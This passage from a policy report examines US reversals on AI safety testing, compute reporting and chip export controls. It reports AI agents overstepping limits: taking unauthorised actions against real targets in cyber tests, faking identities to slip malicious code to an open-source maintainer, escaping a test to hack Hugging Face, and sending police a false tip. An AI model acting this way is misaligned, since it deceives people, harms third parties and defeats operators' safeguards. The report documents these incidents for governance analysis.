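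A harder problem is standing, the rule that a plaintiff must have suffered a specific injury. An early version of the law provided for lawsuits on behalf of the Senate or House, but Congress dropped that provision from the final text. Lawyers at a July 2026 meeting, summarised in Brookings' *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal* (2026), considered other plaintiffs, including the few Americans whom NATO employs directly and companies with NATO contracts. They thought contractors had a clear injury but little desire to sue the current administration.

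If a case did reach judgment, the president's position would be fairly weak, because courts are most sceptical of presidents who act against a statute. But even a victory for Congress might achieve little, because the treaty requires few specific actions from the United States. A president could obey the court and still withhold appointments or block decisions. One participant, citing recent conversations in Europe, said allied governments worried more about such obstruction than about formal exit.

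A similar law for AI would therefore need more than a ban on withdrawal. It could order an agency to share test results with named partners, fund the work for several years and give partner institutes contracts enforceable in American courts. These provisions would give someone a concrete injury to sue over and a reason to defend the arrangement politically. No government has tried such a law for AI testing, so the case for it rests on legal argument.

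### Rejoining after an exit

Under international law, the United States could rejoin the climate agreements in about four months. It could return to the UN climate convention 90 days after filing the papers, and then to the Paris Agreement 30 days after a second filing.

American law makes the timing of a return less certain. To rejoin the convention, a new president could seek another two-thirds vote in the Senate, treat the convention as an executive agreement or rely on the Senate's consent of 1992. Nevitt and Patel think the last route is the most likely and legally sound, and Just Security agrees. But some experts told Scientific American that the old consent does not last forever, and E&E News' *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty* quotes a law professor who says the question has "never been decided". The Senate could avoid this doubt in a future AI treaty by stating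 in its original resolution that its consent also covers a return.

Organisations have often made it easy for states to return by treating their exit as a temporary absence. Indonesia left the UN in 1965, and the Soviet Union and eight allies left the WHO in the 1950s, although neither organisation's founding treaty had an exit clause. All of them came back and accepted that they had only been absent. Helfer notes that returning states often paid part of the dues for the years they had missed. The WHO may be keeping this option open for the United States. According to Brookings, it has maintained that the American exit is invalid while the country's dues remain unpaid.

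These cases show that easy re-entry is practical, but not that it makes states more likely to return. It could also encourage exit, because a government that can come back in four months gives up less by leaving. Requiring returning states to pay their unpaid dues and restarting the three-year bar on giving notice of withdrawal would reduce the incentive to leave.

### Pooled funding and independent secretariats

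When a leader stops paying, the other members can keep the budget the same only by raising their contributions. The percentage increase is the leader's share of the budget divided by everyone else's combined share. If the leader paid 10%, the others must pay about 11% more. If it paid 25%, as the United States did at UNIDO, they must pay a third more, and if it paid half, they must pay twice as much. A coalition can therefore limit the damage by capping the leader's share, though it will start with less money if nobody else makes up the difference.

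Members could also pay several years' contributions at once or set up an endowment. At a return of 4% a year after inflation, for example, £2.5 billion would provide £100 million a year indefinitely. The cost would then be sunk, so the investment models predict that members would be less likely to stop the work. But governments would have to commit the most money when they are least sure of the leader, and the same models predict that many would prefer to wait.

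The evidence for strong secretariats is better but indirect. Heinkelmann-Wild's regression did not isolate the effect of a secretariat's independence, and the contrast between the UN Population Fund and UNRWA suggests that a secretariat's appeals for money do not always work. An AI secretariat could keep test methods, trained staff and records in one place, and reassure each government that the others were still contributing. It would still need access to unreleased models, and Washington could ask American developers to withhold them even if the other members funded the secretariat well.

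## Testing of frontier models by national institutes, 2023 to 2026

### Who pays and who has the models

Britain and the United States announced the first two national institutes for testing frontier models in early November 2023, around the first AI safety summit. The British institute grew out of a government taskforce with £100 million to spend, which had already hired researchers from universities and AI companies. The American institute was an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and Congress allowed the office up to $10 million in its first full year. Britain has since budgeted roughly £66 million a year for its institute, which had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. Bloomberg describes the British institute as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to *White House wants US review before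 UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

The United States has never been the leading funder of testing. The British budget is more than eight times the first American one. Other governments could cheaply replace any funding Washington withdrew, but they could not replace the American models. American developers decide whether a foreign government sees a new model before release, and they have agreed to give this access voluntarily.

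Joint testing by Britain and the United States worked well in 2024. The two governments signed a cooperation agreement in April, and late in the year their institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet together before release. In November the two countries launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco with Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the EU.

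The network ran joint tests, partly to learn how small differences in method change the results. The first used Meta's Llama 3.1, and the second, in early 2025, compared how two models behaved in ten languages. Anyone could already download the weights of all three models, so the tests did not require access to anything unreleased, and the network never gave its members a right to such access.

### After the American institute changed its mission

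In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as AI systems helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and on assessing foreign AI systems. It would also resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Britain had dropped the word "safety" four months earlier, when its AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute.

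The partners mostly continued their work. The network ran a third joint exercise in mid-2025, on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Australia, which had belonged to the network without a dedicated institute, announced one in November 2025 with A$29.9 million in funding. Canada did not withdraw the C$50 million over five years that it had promised its own institute in 2024. In December 2025 the network, still with all ten members, renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

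This looks resilient by the three measures Heinkelmann-Wild used for older institutions, since membership, activity and spending (where governments publish budgets) all held up. Australia's decision is the most informative, because a government that expected American cooperation to collapse would have had good reason to wait.

It was a mild test, though, because the United States changed its institute's purpose but stayed in the network and kept testing models with Britain. The two institutes were still publishing joint work in 2026, including their assessment of Kimi K3. Governments had also set most of their 2025 budgets before Lutnick's announcement. The network's new name describes a narrower purpose, the science of measuring AI systems. Members may have kept the United States in partly by giving up the idea that the network should judge which models are safe enough.

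### The licence order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and its safeguards sent some questions on subjects such as cybersecurity to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and was for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

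Three days later Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide either version to any "foreign person" anywhere. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. The letter followed within about a day. It covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, after 18 days.

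As worded, the order would have required British officials to get a licence because they are foreign persons, even though it was not about testing institutes. The government relied on export control law, but it is unsettled whether a foreigner who uses a model on an American server has received an export, since the software never leaves the country. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers.

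Rasser accepts that the technical worry may have been justified, but objects that no trusted process existed for checking it, so the government went straight to an emergency export control and gave Anthropic no specific details. He also notes that the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on the use of its models. An observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity. Either explanation is discouraging for a partner government, which cannot forecast a decision that depends on one company's phone call to the Treasury or on a quarrel between a company and the Pentagon.

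### Britain loses early access

The British institute kept working with Anthropic over the summer and tested Mythos 5, which was otherwise available only to selected American organisations. At the start of September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to American organisations without giving it to the institute first. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners.

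On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners. According to Stan, the official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

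The order of events is less clear than later news reports suggest. The White House request became public about three weeks after Mythos 5.1 was released, yet Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, and Kommersant both present Anthropic's decision on the model as a result of that request. Perhaps the White House had asked privately much earlier, which would fit the official's description of a standing policy. Anthropic had lost two products for 18 days in June, so it would probably have complied with even an informal request.

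The other possibility is that Anthropic was being cautious for its own reasons. In August the British institute had disclosed that agents in its cyber tests had acted against real targets outside their task. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainers did not accept the code, and investigators found no real harm. Afterwards Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations. If this was why the institute did not test Mythos 5.1 before release, the first weeks of lost access did not result from an American policy reversal.

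OpenAI's conduct does not settle the matter. Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with a policy covering every new model, unless American reviewers had finished with the model first.

### The arguments for and against an American first look

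Washington's stated reason has some merit. A model that finds software flaws quickly endangers any network whose owners have not yet fixed them, and Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 and its general-use counterpart, Fable 5.1, as its strongest released models for cyber tasks. If American agencies see such a model first, they can repair their own systems before more people have access to it. Each extra testing site also adds some risk of a leak or an accident, and the August incident is the best evidence of that risk.

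It is unclear how much risk the British institute adds. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, told The Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, Washington would reduce the danger more by improving security at the companies than by making Britain wait. Britain is also a close intelligence partner of the United States, and developers can fix the flaws that British testers find in American models. According to Ticong, findings by government testers had already led Anthropic to change its defences.

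Kommersant reports that President Trump gave a different reason, saying that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. Britain could meet the security objection by waiting its turn or tightening its controls, but it could do little about an objection to foreign involvement as such. A partner trying to judge whether access will last therefore has to guess which reason mattered more, and in September the public evidence supported either.

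In Britain the loss caused concern inside the institute and the wider civil service, people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the Cabinet Office would say publicly only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic. The developers raised no objection to the White House request, according to Kommersant, which cites Politico. American manufacturers did lobby against their own government's sanctions in 1982, but they were losing pipeline orders, whereas a developer loses no sales when it misses a British test.

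### What has resumed since October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that the British institute could again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It credited private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the report, according to The Straits Times, so the best way to check it is to look at what the institute has tested.

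| Model | British access in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Tested over the summer, with cyber safeguards off |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tested before its release on 3 September, with cyber safeguards off |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not tested before its release at the start of September |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's safety report on the model includes British tests |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Tested by 1 December, with cyber safeguards off |

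Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November with a system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. The contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review published two days later, show that the card has a section on testing by the British institute. The institute had therefore almost certainly begun its work before the release, and Anthropic seems to have resumed cooperating with it within a month of the Telegraph's report.

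The evidence on OpenAI comes from the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that testers ask a model to break into. The institute must have had OpenAI's help to test with the cyber safeguards off, because customers cannot normally switch them off. The published account does not make clear whether the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release. The institute expects to test other developers' models on the same range later.

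Both American interventions ended quickly, since the Telegraph's story came 17 days after Politico's. A British minister in late September could reasonably have put the chance of an American return well above the 1 in 7 that justified staying open in the worked example. But these episodes are weak evidence of how partners would respond to a long exclusion, because three weeks is too short for a finance ministry to rewrite a budget.

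The two governments also did not settle their wider disagreement over regulation. On 12 October, the day after the reversal became public, Narayan was due to argue in a speech that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. Butcher notes that Trump believes American developers should largely police themselves. Britain regained its access without changing its position on regulation, but it did not get a promise that Washington would not repeat the request.

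### What an outside tester needs

Government institutes get different levels of access to the models they test. At the lowest level, testers use the same interface as paying customers. At a deeper level, the developer switches off the safeguards so that testers can see what the model could do if someone got past them. The developer may also share details of how the safeguards work, such as data on the classifiers, smaller programs that screen questions and answers. According to Ticong, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government testers systems at several stages of development, along with unreleased versions and internal security information.

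Testers also need time to write tasks, run the model on each one many times, read the transcripts, and repeat the test when a result looks like an artifact of the setup. If they find a weakness, the developer needs time to fix it and let them test again. Testing and repair are most useful before release, while the developer can still change the safeguards.

To test a model, an institute needs computing power to host simulated networks and the programs that grade the answers. If the model is open-weight, the institute also has to run the model itself. A closed model runs on the developer's servers, so a developer that grants access also supplies much of the computing power.

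Testing also takes expertise. The institute needs people who can build a realistic network to attack, who know what a biologist would find helpful, and who notice when a model behaves differently because it has detected that it is being tested. The institute consulted Britain's National Cyber Security Centre for Zero Energy.

After the August incident, the institute also needed a more secure environment for testing. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened controls on internet access and began to monitor tests while they ran. It was able to resume most evaluations by the start of October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), so the American request partly overlapped with the pause. In the meantime, the institute tested GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated setting, where another AI model simulated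 the outside world and no action could reach a real computer.

An American reversal removes the deeper kinds of access and the time for testing before release, but leaves other access in place. Even a request that Britain wait can have this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer finishes a model six weeks before release, American reviewers take four weeks, and the British tests need three. The British then have only two weeks, too little time to finish their tests, even though the US government has not refused them anything.

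### An institute with nothing new to test

An institute can keep its budget and staff but lose access to the models it exists to test. The members of the Open Skies Treaty are in a similar position, since they kept their aircraft and crews but can no longer fly over Russia. An institute's loss of access would be hard to see from outside, and counting its publications might not reveal it. The British institute published its results on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, four days after Politico's story, and the account of its new security measures three days later.

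Losing access would also damage expertise over time, because testers need new models to design good tests. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, so the institute built harder ranges. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, but its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every completed run. The range had become too easy to measure further progress. An institute without access to the newest models might not discover this for months, and would keep reporting reassuring results from an outdated test.

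Staff might also leave. Researchers who could earn far more at a developer presumably join a government institute partly to see models before anyone else does. No public figures show whether any of them left over the events of September, and a few weeks without one company's model is unlikely to have led many to leave. A year without it might, and the institute could then decline before any government cut its budget. The main weakness of the view that sunk costs will keep testing going is that skills, unlike buildings and computers, need constant renewal, which depends in large part on access to American companies' models.

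### Putting access into law or contract

Britain's access depends on goodwill, and the obvious remedy is to make it a contractual obligation. How much that would help depends on how Washington intervenes. The September request had no legal force, as far as anyone has reported, so a developer with a signed contract to provide models to the British institute would have had a reason to decline, or at least to ask the White House to put its demand in writing. The June order was legally binding and carried penalties, and such an order would override almost any commercial contract. A contract therefore protects a partner against informal requests, which are the easiest way for Washington to reverse course, and forces an administration determined to cut access to do so openly, where companies and Congress can challenge it.

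A British law could go further and make pre-release testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. The EU already has a related power, since its AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model on the European market to evaluate it. But Anthropic was not selling Mythos 5.1 in Britain, so a law that applied only to models on the market would not cover it. If two governments made conflicting demands about a model that was on sale in Britain, its developer would probably obey the one that could hurt it more, as European companies did over Iran. If that were the other government, the developer might withdraw the model from Britain.

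The measures Narayan was preparing in October would not create such a right. They would require operators of critical infrastructure to do more to report AI-related security breaches, so the government would learn about attacks after they happen.

Rasser wants Congress to create an agency to review the security of frontier models, with emergency legal powers that fall short of an export ban and protection against capture by industry. Foreign testers would benefit because they could plan around a known procedure. An obvious weakness is that whoever holds the presidency could politicise the agency. Rasser anticipates this objection and replies that the current arrangement is worse, because companies' private, unchecked claims already decide what the government does. That seems right about June. It is less clear that an agency would have prevented the September request, since the White House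 could still have asked the same companies for the same favour.

### Recognising each other's tests

Rasser also wants American reviews to lead towards mutual recognition with allies, in which each government accepts the other's tests in place of its own. The United States and the EU have had such an arrangement for inspections of drug factories since 2017. The American regulator assessed each EU country's inspectors before relying on them, and finished approving those of all 28 states then in the EU in July 2019.

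For AI, recognition of test results could run in either direction, with very different effects on a partner. If Britain accepted American results, that would answer Washington's security objection, because the models would stay in American hands and Britain would receive only a report. Britain would save money and could advise British companies sooner, but it could no longer notice what the American testers had missed. It would also have less reason to keep its own experts, so the next American policy reversal would hurt it more.

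If the United States accepted British test results as part of its own review, American developers would want Britain to have early access to their models and would complain if the White House interfered. No developer had that motive in September. Such an arrangement would be difficult to reach because Washington wants to review models first, and an administration that distrusts foreign bodies would be reluctant to accept their results.

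The medicines agreement also worked because inspection standards stay much the same for years. A single model can make a frontier test out of date, as happened to Zero Energy, so governments would have to recognise an institute's competence and leave it free to change its tests. The network's joint exercises are a reasonable start because they make different countries' results more comparable. But governments are still not close to accepting a foreign result on a question such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

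### Testing after release, and testing open models

An institute that could test models only after release could still study the public version and warn the developer and users about any dangers. This is acceptable for most commercial models, though less useful than earlier testing, but it works poorly for the models that worry governments most. Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted American organisations, so a British tester could not get access as an ordinary customer. Its twin, Fable 5.1, was generally available, but its safeguards blocked much of the biological and cyber work that testers would want to measure. Testers could study how well the safeguards held, but not how dangerous the model would be if they failed.

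National institutes can fall back on open-weight models, which Washington cannot easily take away and whose safeguards testers can remove themselves. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models from China, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An institute that could test only open models would therefore see roughly the capabilities that frontier models had half a year earlier.

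Even so, models can improve substantially in half a year. About five months after the institute reported that a model had beaten its simulated small-company network, a model that could beat Zero Energy was released. A tester with access only to open models could have missed that entire advance while American developers were already using it.

An open model can also replace a closed one only in tests of ability. In the institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. If models from one company differ this much in what they tend to do, tests of a Chinese model are a poor guide to how the next American one will behave.

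Testing open-weight models keeps testers in practice, so they can start quickly if they regain access to closed models. This fallback also depends on decisions in Beijing, because the strongest open models are Chinese. Published weights cannot be recalled, but Chinese developers could stop releasing new ones, and a government that had built its testing around them would then be waiting for a second government to restore access.

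## Compute reporting and chip export controls

A government that cannot test an unreleased model can still require its developer to report how much computing power was used to train it. This figure reveals little about what the model can do, but the developer can report it without giving anyone access to the model. Export controls on AI chips, or on the machines that make them, restrict access to computing power, but the exporting country loses sales for as long as the controls last. The United States has reversed its policy on both reporting and chip exports since January 2025, so its partners' responses can show whether they treat reporting, which costs little, differently from export controls.

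### What a compute report contains

Most rules count the arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. One way to estimate the total is from the model's size and the amount of training text, at roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. The other way is from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days.

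An auditor can check a company's reported compute total against the time its chips ran. If the chips ran for twice as long as that total requires, the company has to explain the difference. The auditor can also check chip purchases, electricity bills and cloud invoices, and employees can report the company if it lies. Honest companies may still reach different totals, because they have to decide whether to count the compute used for failed runs, for generating text with another model, and for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards.

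One hidden run is hard to find among everything else a large company computes. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every use of their chips and let outside auditors check the log. They think a company under pressure could cheat the basic version, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. A company with a million H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations a year, so if the error means 6% of all the company's computing, it would be enough for seven runs of 10²⁶ operations. Such audits could probably show that a company had moved most of its chips away from frontier research, but they probably could not detect a single hidden run.

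Developers have usually kept figures on their compute use secret from competitors. Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its compute between uses and plans to let outside evaluators verify the numbers, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The main argument for a legal duty to publish such figures is that a company can stop voluntary reporting whenever it likes.

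### The American rule and its revocation

In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to tell the government about any training run above 10²⁶ operations, share the results of their safety tests and describe how they protected the model's weights. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters. No publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ at the time. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry. The administration said in January 2024 that companies would start reporting (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*).

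In September 2024 the Commerce Department drafted a rule to make the reports quarterly and have them cover runs planned for the next six months. The department expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies and take them about 5,000 hours a year in total, or about two months of one employee's time per company if there were 15.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. He could end the reporting duty without Congress because Biden had created it by executive order. The duty was also a small burden, so companies had spent too little on compliance to have much reason to defend it.

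### What Europe and South Korea did

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, about six months after the American revocation. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

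The EU's notification duty applies to models sold in Europe, wherever they were trained. American developers that sell there must therefore still notify the EU, even though the US government no longer requires such a notice. But a developer would probably not have to notify the EU about a model it kept for its own use or gave only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, a few weeks before the revocation. The government then set the threshold for the act's safety duties at 10²⁶ operations, and the law took effect in January 2026, a year after the United States abandoned the same threshold. Developers of models above the threshold must assess the models' risks and submit the results to the science ministry, although the government promised not to fine anyone for at least a year.

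No other government seems to have dropped a compute-reporting rule because the United States did. This is weak evidence of resilience, because hardly any other government had one. The American reversal may have done more to discourage new rules. British ministers delayed a planned AI bill in early 2025, and people in the governing party said at the time that this was partly to stay close to the new US administration. Keohane's theory predicts this pattern, in which existing arrangements last but new ones become harder to create.

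The United States put pressure on the European rules. Vice President Vance warned against excessive regulation at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. In April the American mission to the EU objected to the draft code of practice, which tells developers how to meet the AI Act's duties. In August Trump threatened tariffs and limits on exports of American chips against countries whose digital taxes or regulations discriminated against American companies. That threat concerned digital rules in general, but it could make a nearly free reporting rule expensive for any government that needs the chips.

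The Commission published the code in July 2025 and let the duties begin on time, although dozens of large European companies had asked for a pause. In November it proposed delaying the act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months, but it kept the 10²⁵ threshold. American pressure may have mattered little, since the Commission said that technical standards were not ready and European companies had also lobbied for the delay. Cost could explain why the Commission delayed the high-risk rules but kept the threshold, because those rules would burden thousands of European businesses, while the threshold affects a few developers, most of them American.

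### American states and a new federal demand

Trump's revocation did not bind the American states either. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the approach as one where companies design and disclose their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. All three laws use the 10²⁶ figure from Biden's order, but mainly to decide which developers they cover. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

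Illinois will require these companies to hire independent auditors from 2028 and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if someone may soon die or be badly hurt. It can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York had planned fines ten times as high but cut them to bring its law closer to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine for a first violation would be 0.01% of that revenue in Illinois and 3% in Europe.

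These laws also survived federal opposition. The president had ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that hindered a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Illinois' governor signed that state's law about seven months after the order. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, Dougherty (2026) reports, so few large developers could avoid them. All three laws let developers follow a substantially equivalent federal standard instead, so the states would not have to rewrite them if the federal government reversed course again and adopted one.

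In October 2026 the federal government returned to compulsory reporting, in a different form. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's real website during testing, and that in another test a model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, responded that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. It called this "not optional" but named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

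Federal agencies quickly added some detail. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design the reporting process. Three agencies then published voluntary practices that define a control incident as one where an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that defeat its operator's safeguards. Companies can also report near misses. Hoefer points out that a candid report helps someone suing the company as much as someone trying to prevent the next accident, so companies may write cautiously or report late. The Philadelphia police complained that Anthropic took about two months to find and report the false tip.

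A compute report can warn a government about a large model before anyone uses it, while an incident report comes after something has gone wrong. The new reports also go to American agencies, so a partner government would depend on Washington to share them. Congress has not written either reporting duty into law, although a House bill of June 2026 would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026)).

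### Frontier models below the threshold

Any rule based on training compute may soon cover the wrong models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the total includes reinforcement learning, and many of the models took considerably fewer operations. Commenter Vladimir Nesov notes there that because Kaplan wrote "most", the strongest models could have used more.

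Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a rule based only on a threshold of 10²⁶ training FLOPs will miss some capable models and had already missed a serious incident, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. California's SB 53 did not cover the hack, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

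*California SB 53* (2025) includes a legislative finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers since June 2026. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, objected that this would burden smaller developers and help richer ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Anthropic is one of the richer developers, so it is fair to suspect self-interest. But a revenue test like those in the states would exempt small companies from the heaviest duties at any compute threshold. McCandlish also expects the lower threshold to cover more models from Anthropic than from most competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently.

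Lowering the threshold helps only briefly. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, which is below even the European threshold. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law, and can designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users. A threshold written into a treaty would be harder to change, especially if the amendment needed the consent of a government that had lost interest.

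Kaplan's figures weaken the link between the compute used in a training run and what the resulting model can do, though Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This change would be less of a problem for a government that monitors total chip capacity than for one that monitors individual runs, which helps explain why export controls count chips.

### Dutch and Japanese limits on chipmaking machines

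Making an advanced chip requires lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, the most advanced kind. The Dutch government has blocked it from shipping them to China since 2019, when the first Trump administration lobbied against a sale. ASML also leads in older immersion machines, where it competes with Japan's Nikon. Tokyo Electron sells much of the equipment for coating and etching the silicon.

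In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China, then spent months persuading the Netherlands and Japan to join. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, said that the Netherlands would not simply copy the American measures. Both countries agreed to limits in January 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of equipment in July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for its newer immersion lithography machines in September.

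The lost sales are hard to see in company accounts. ASML expected the controls to reduce its sales to China by 10% to 15% in 2024, or about €0.7 billion to €1.1 billion based on its 2023 sales there. Yet its sales to China rose from €2.9 billion in 2022 to €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024. Chinese chipmakers were buying as many permitted machines as they could, partly because they feared tighter limits. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales also rose, from about a quarter to more than 40%.

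So for two years these limits cost little compared with the sales boom that fear of further limits had helped to create. ASML warned in October 2025 that its Chinese sales would fall significantly in 2026. Dutch commitment will therefore be harder to sustain after the boom, when customers are already well stocked and each refused licence matters more.

### American reversals on chips

The United States has been much less consistent in its export controls on AI chips than in those on the machines that make them. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control office of Biden's Commerce Department, issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers and capped sales of AI chips to most of them. After complaints from industry and allies, the Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues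 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts.

Nvidia had weakened its H20 chip so that it could legally sell it in China. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for these sales, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. In July the administration said it would grant the licences after all, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25%. By the measure in American export rules, the H200 has nearly seven times the processing performance of the H20.

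The United States then tightened its policy again. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, which the controls on shipments did not clearly prevent. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipments.

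The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s. That many chips would need roughly ten years to complete a 10²⁶-operation training run, so the rule covers far smaller customers than any compute-reporting law. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

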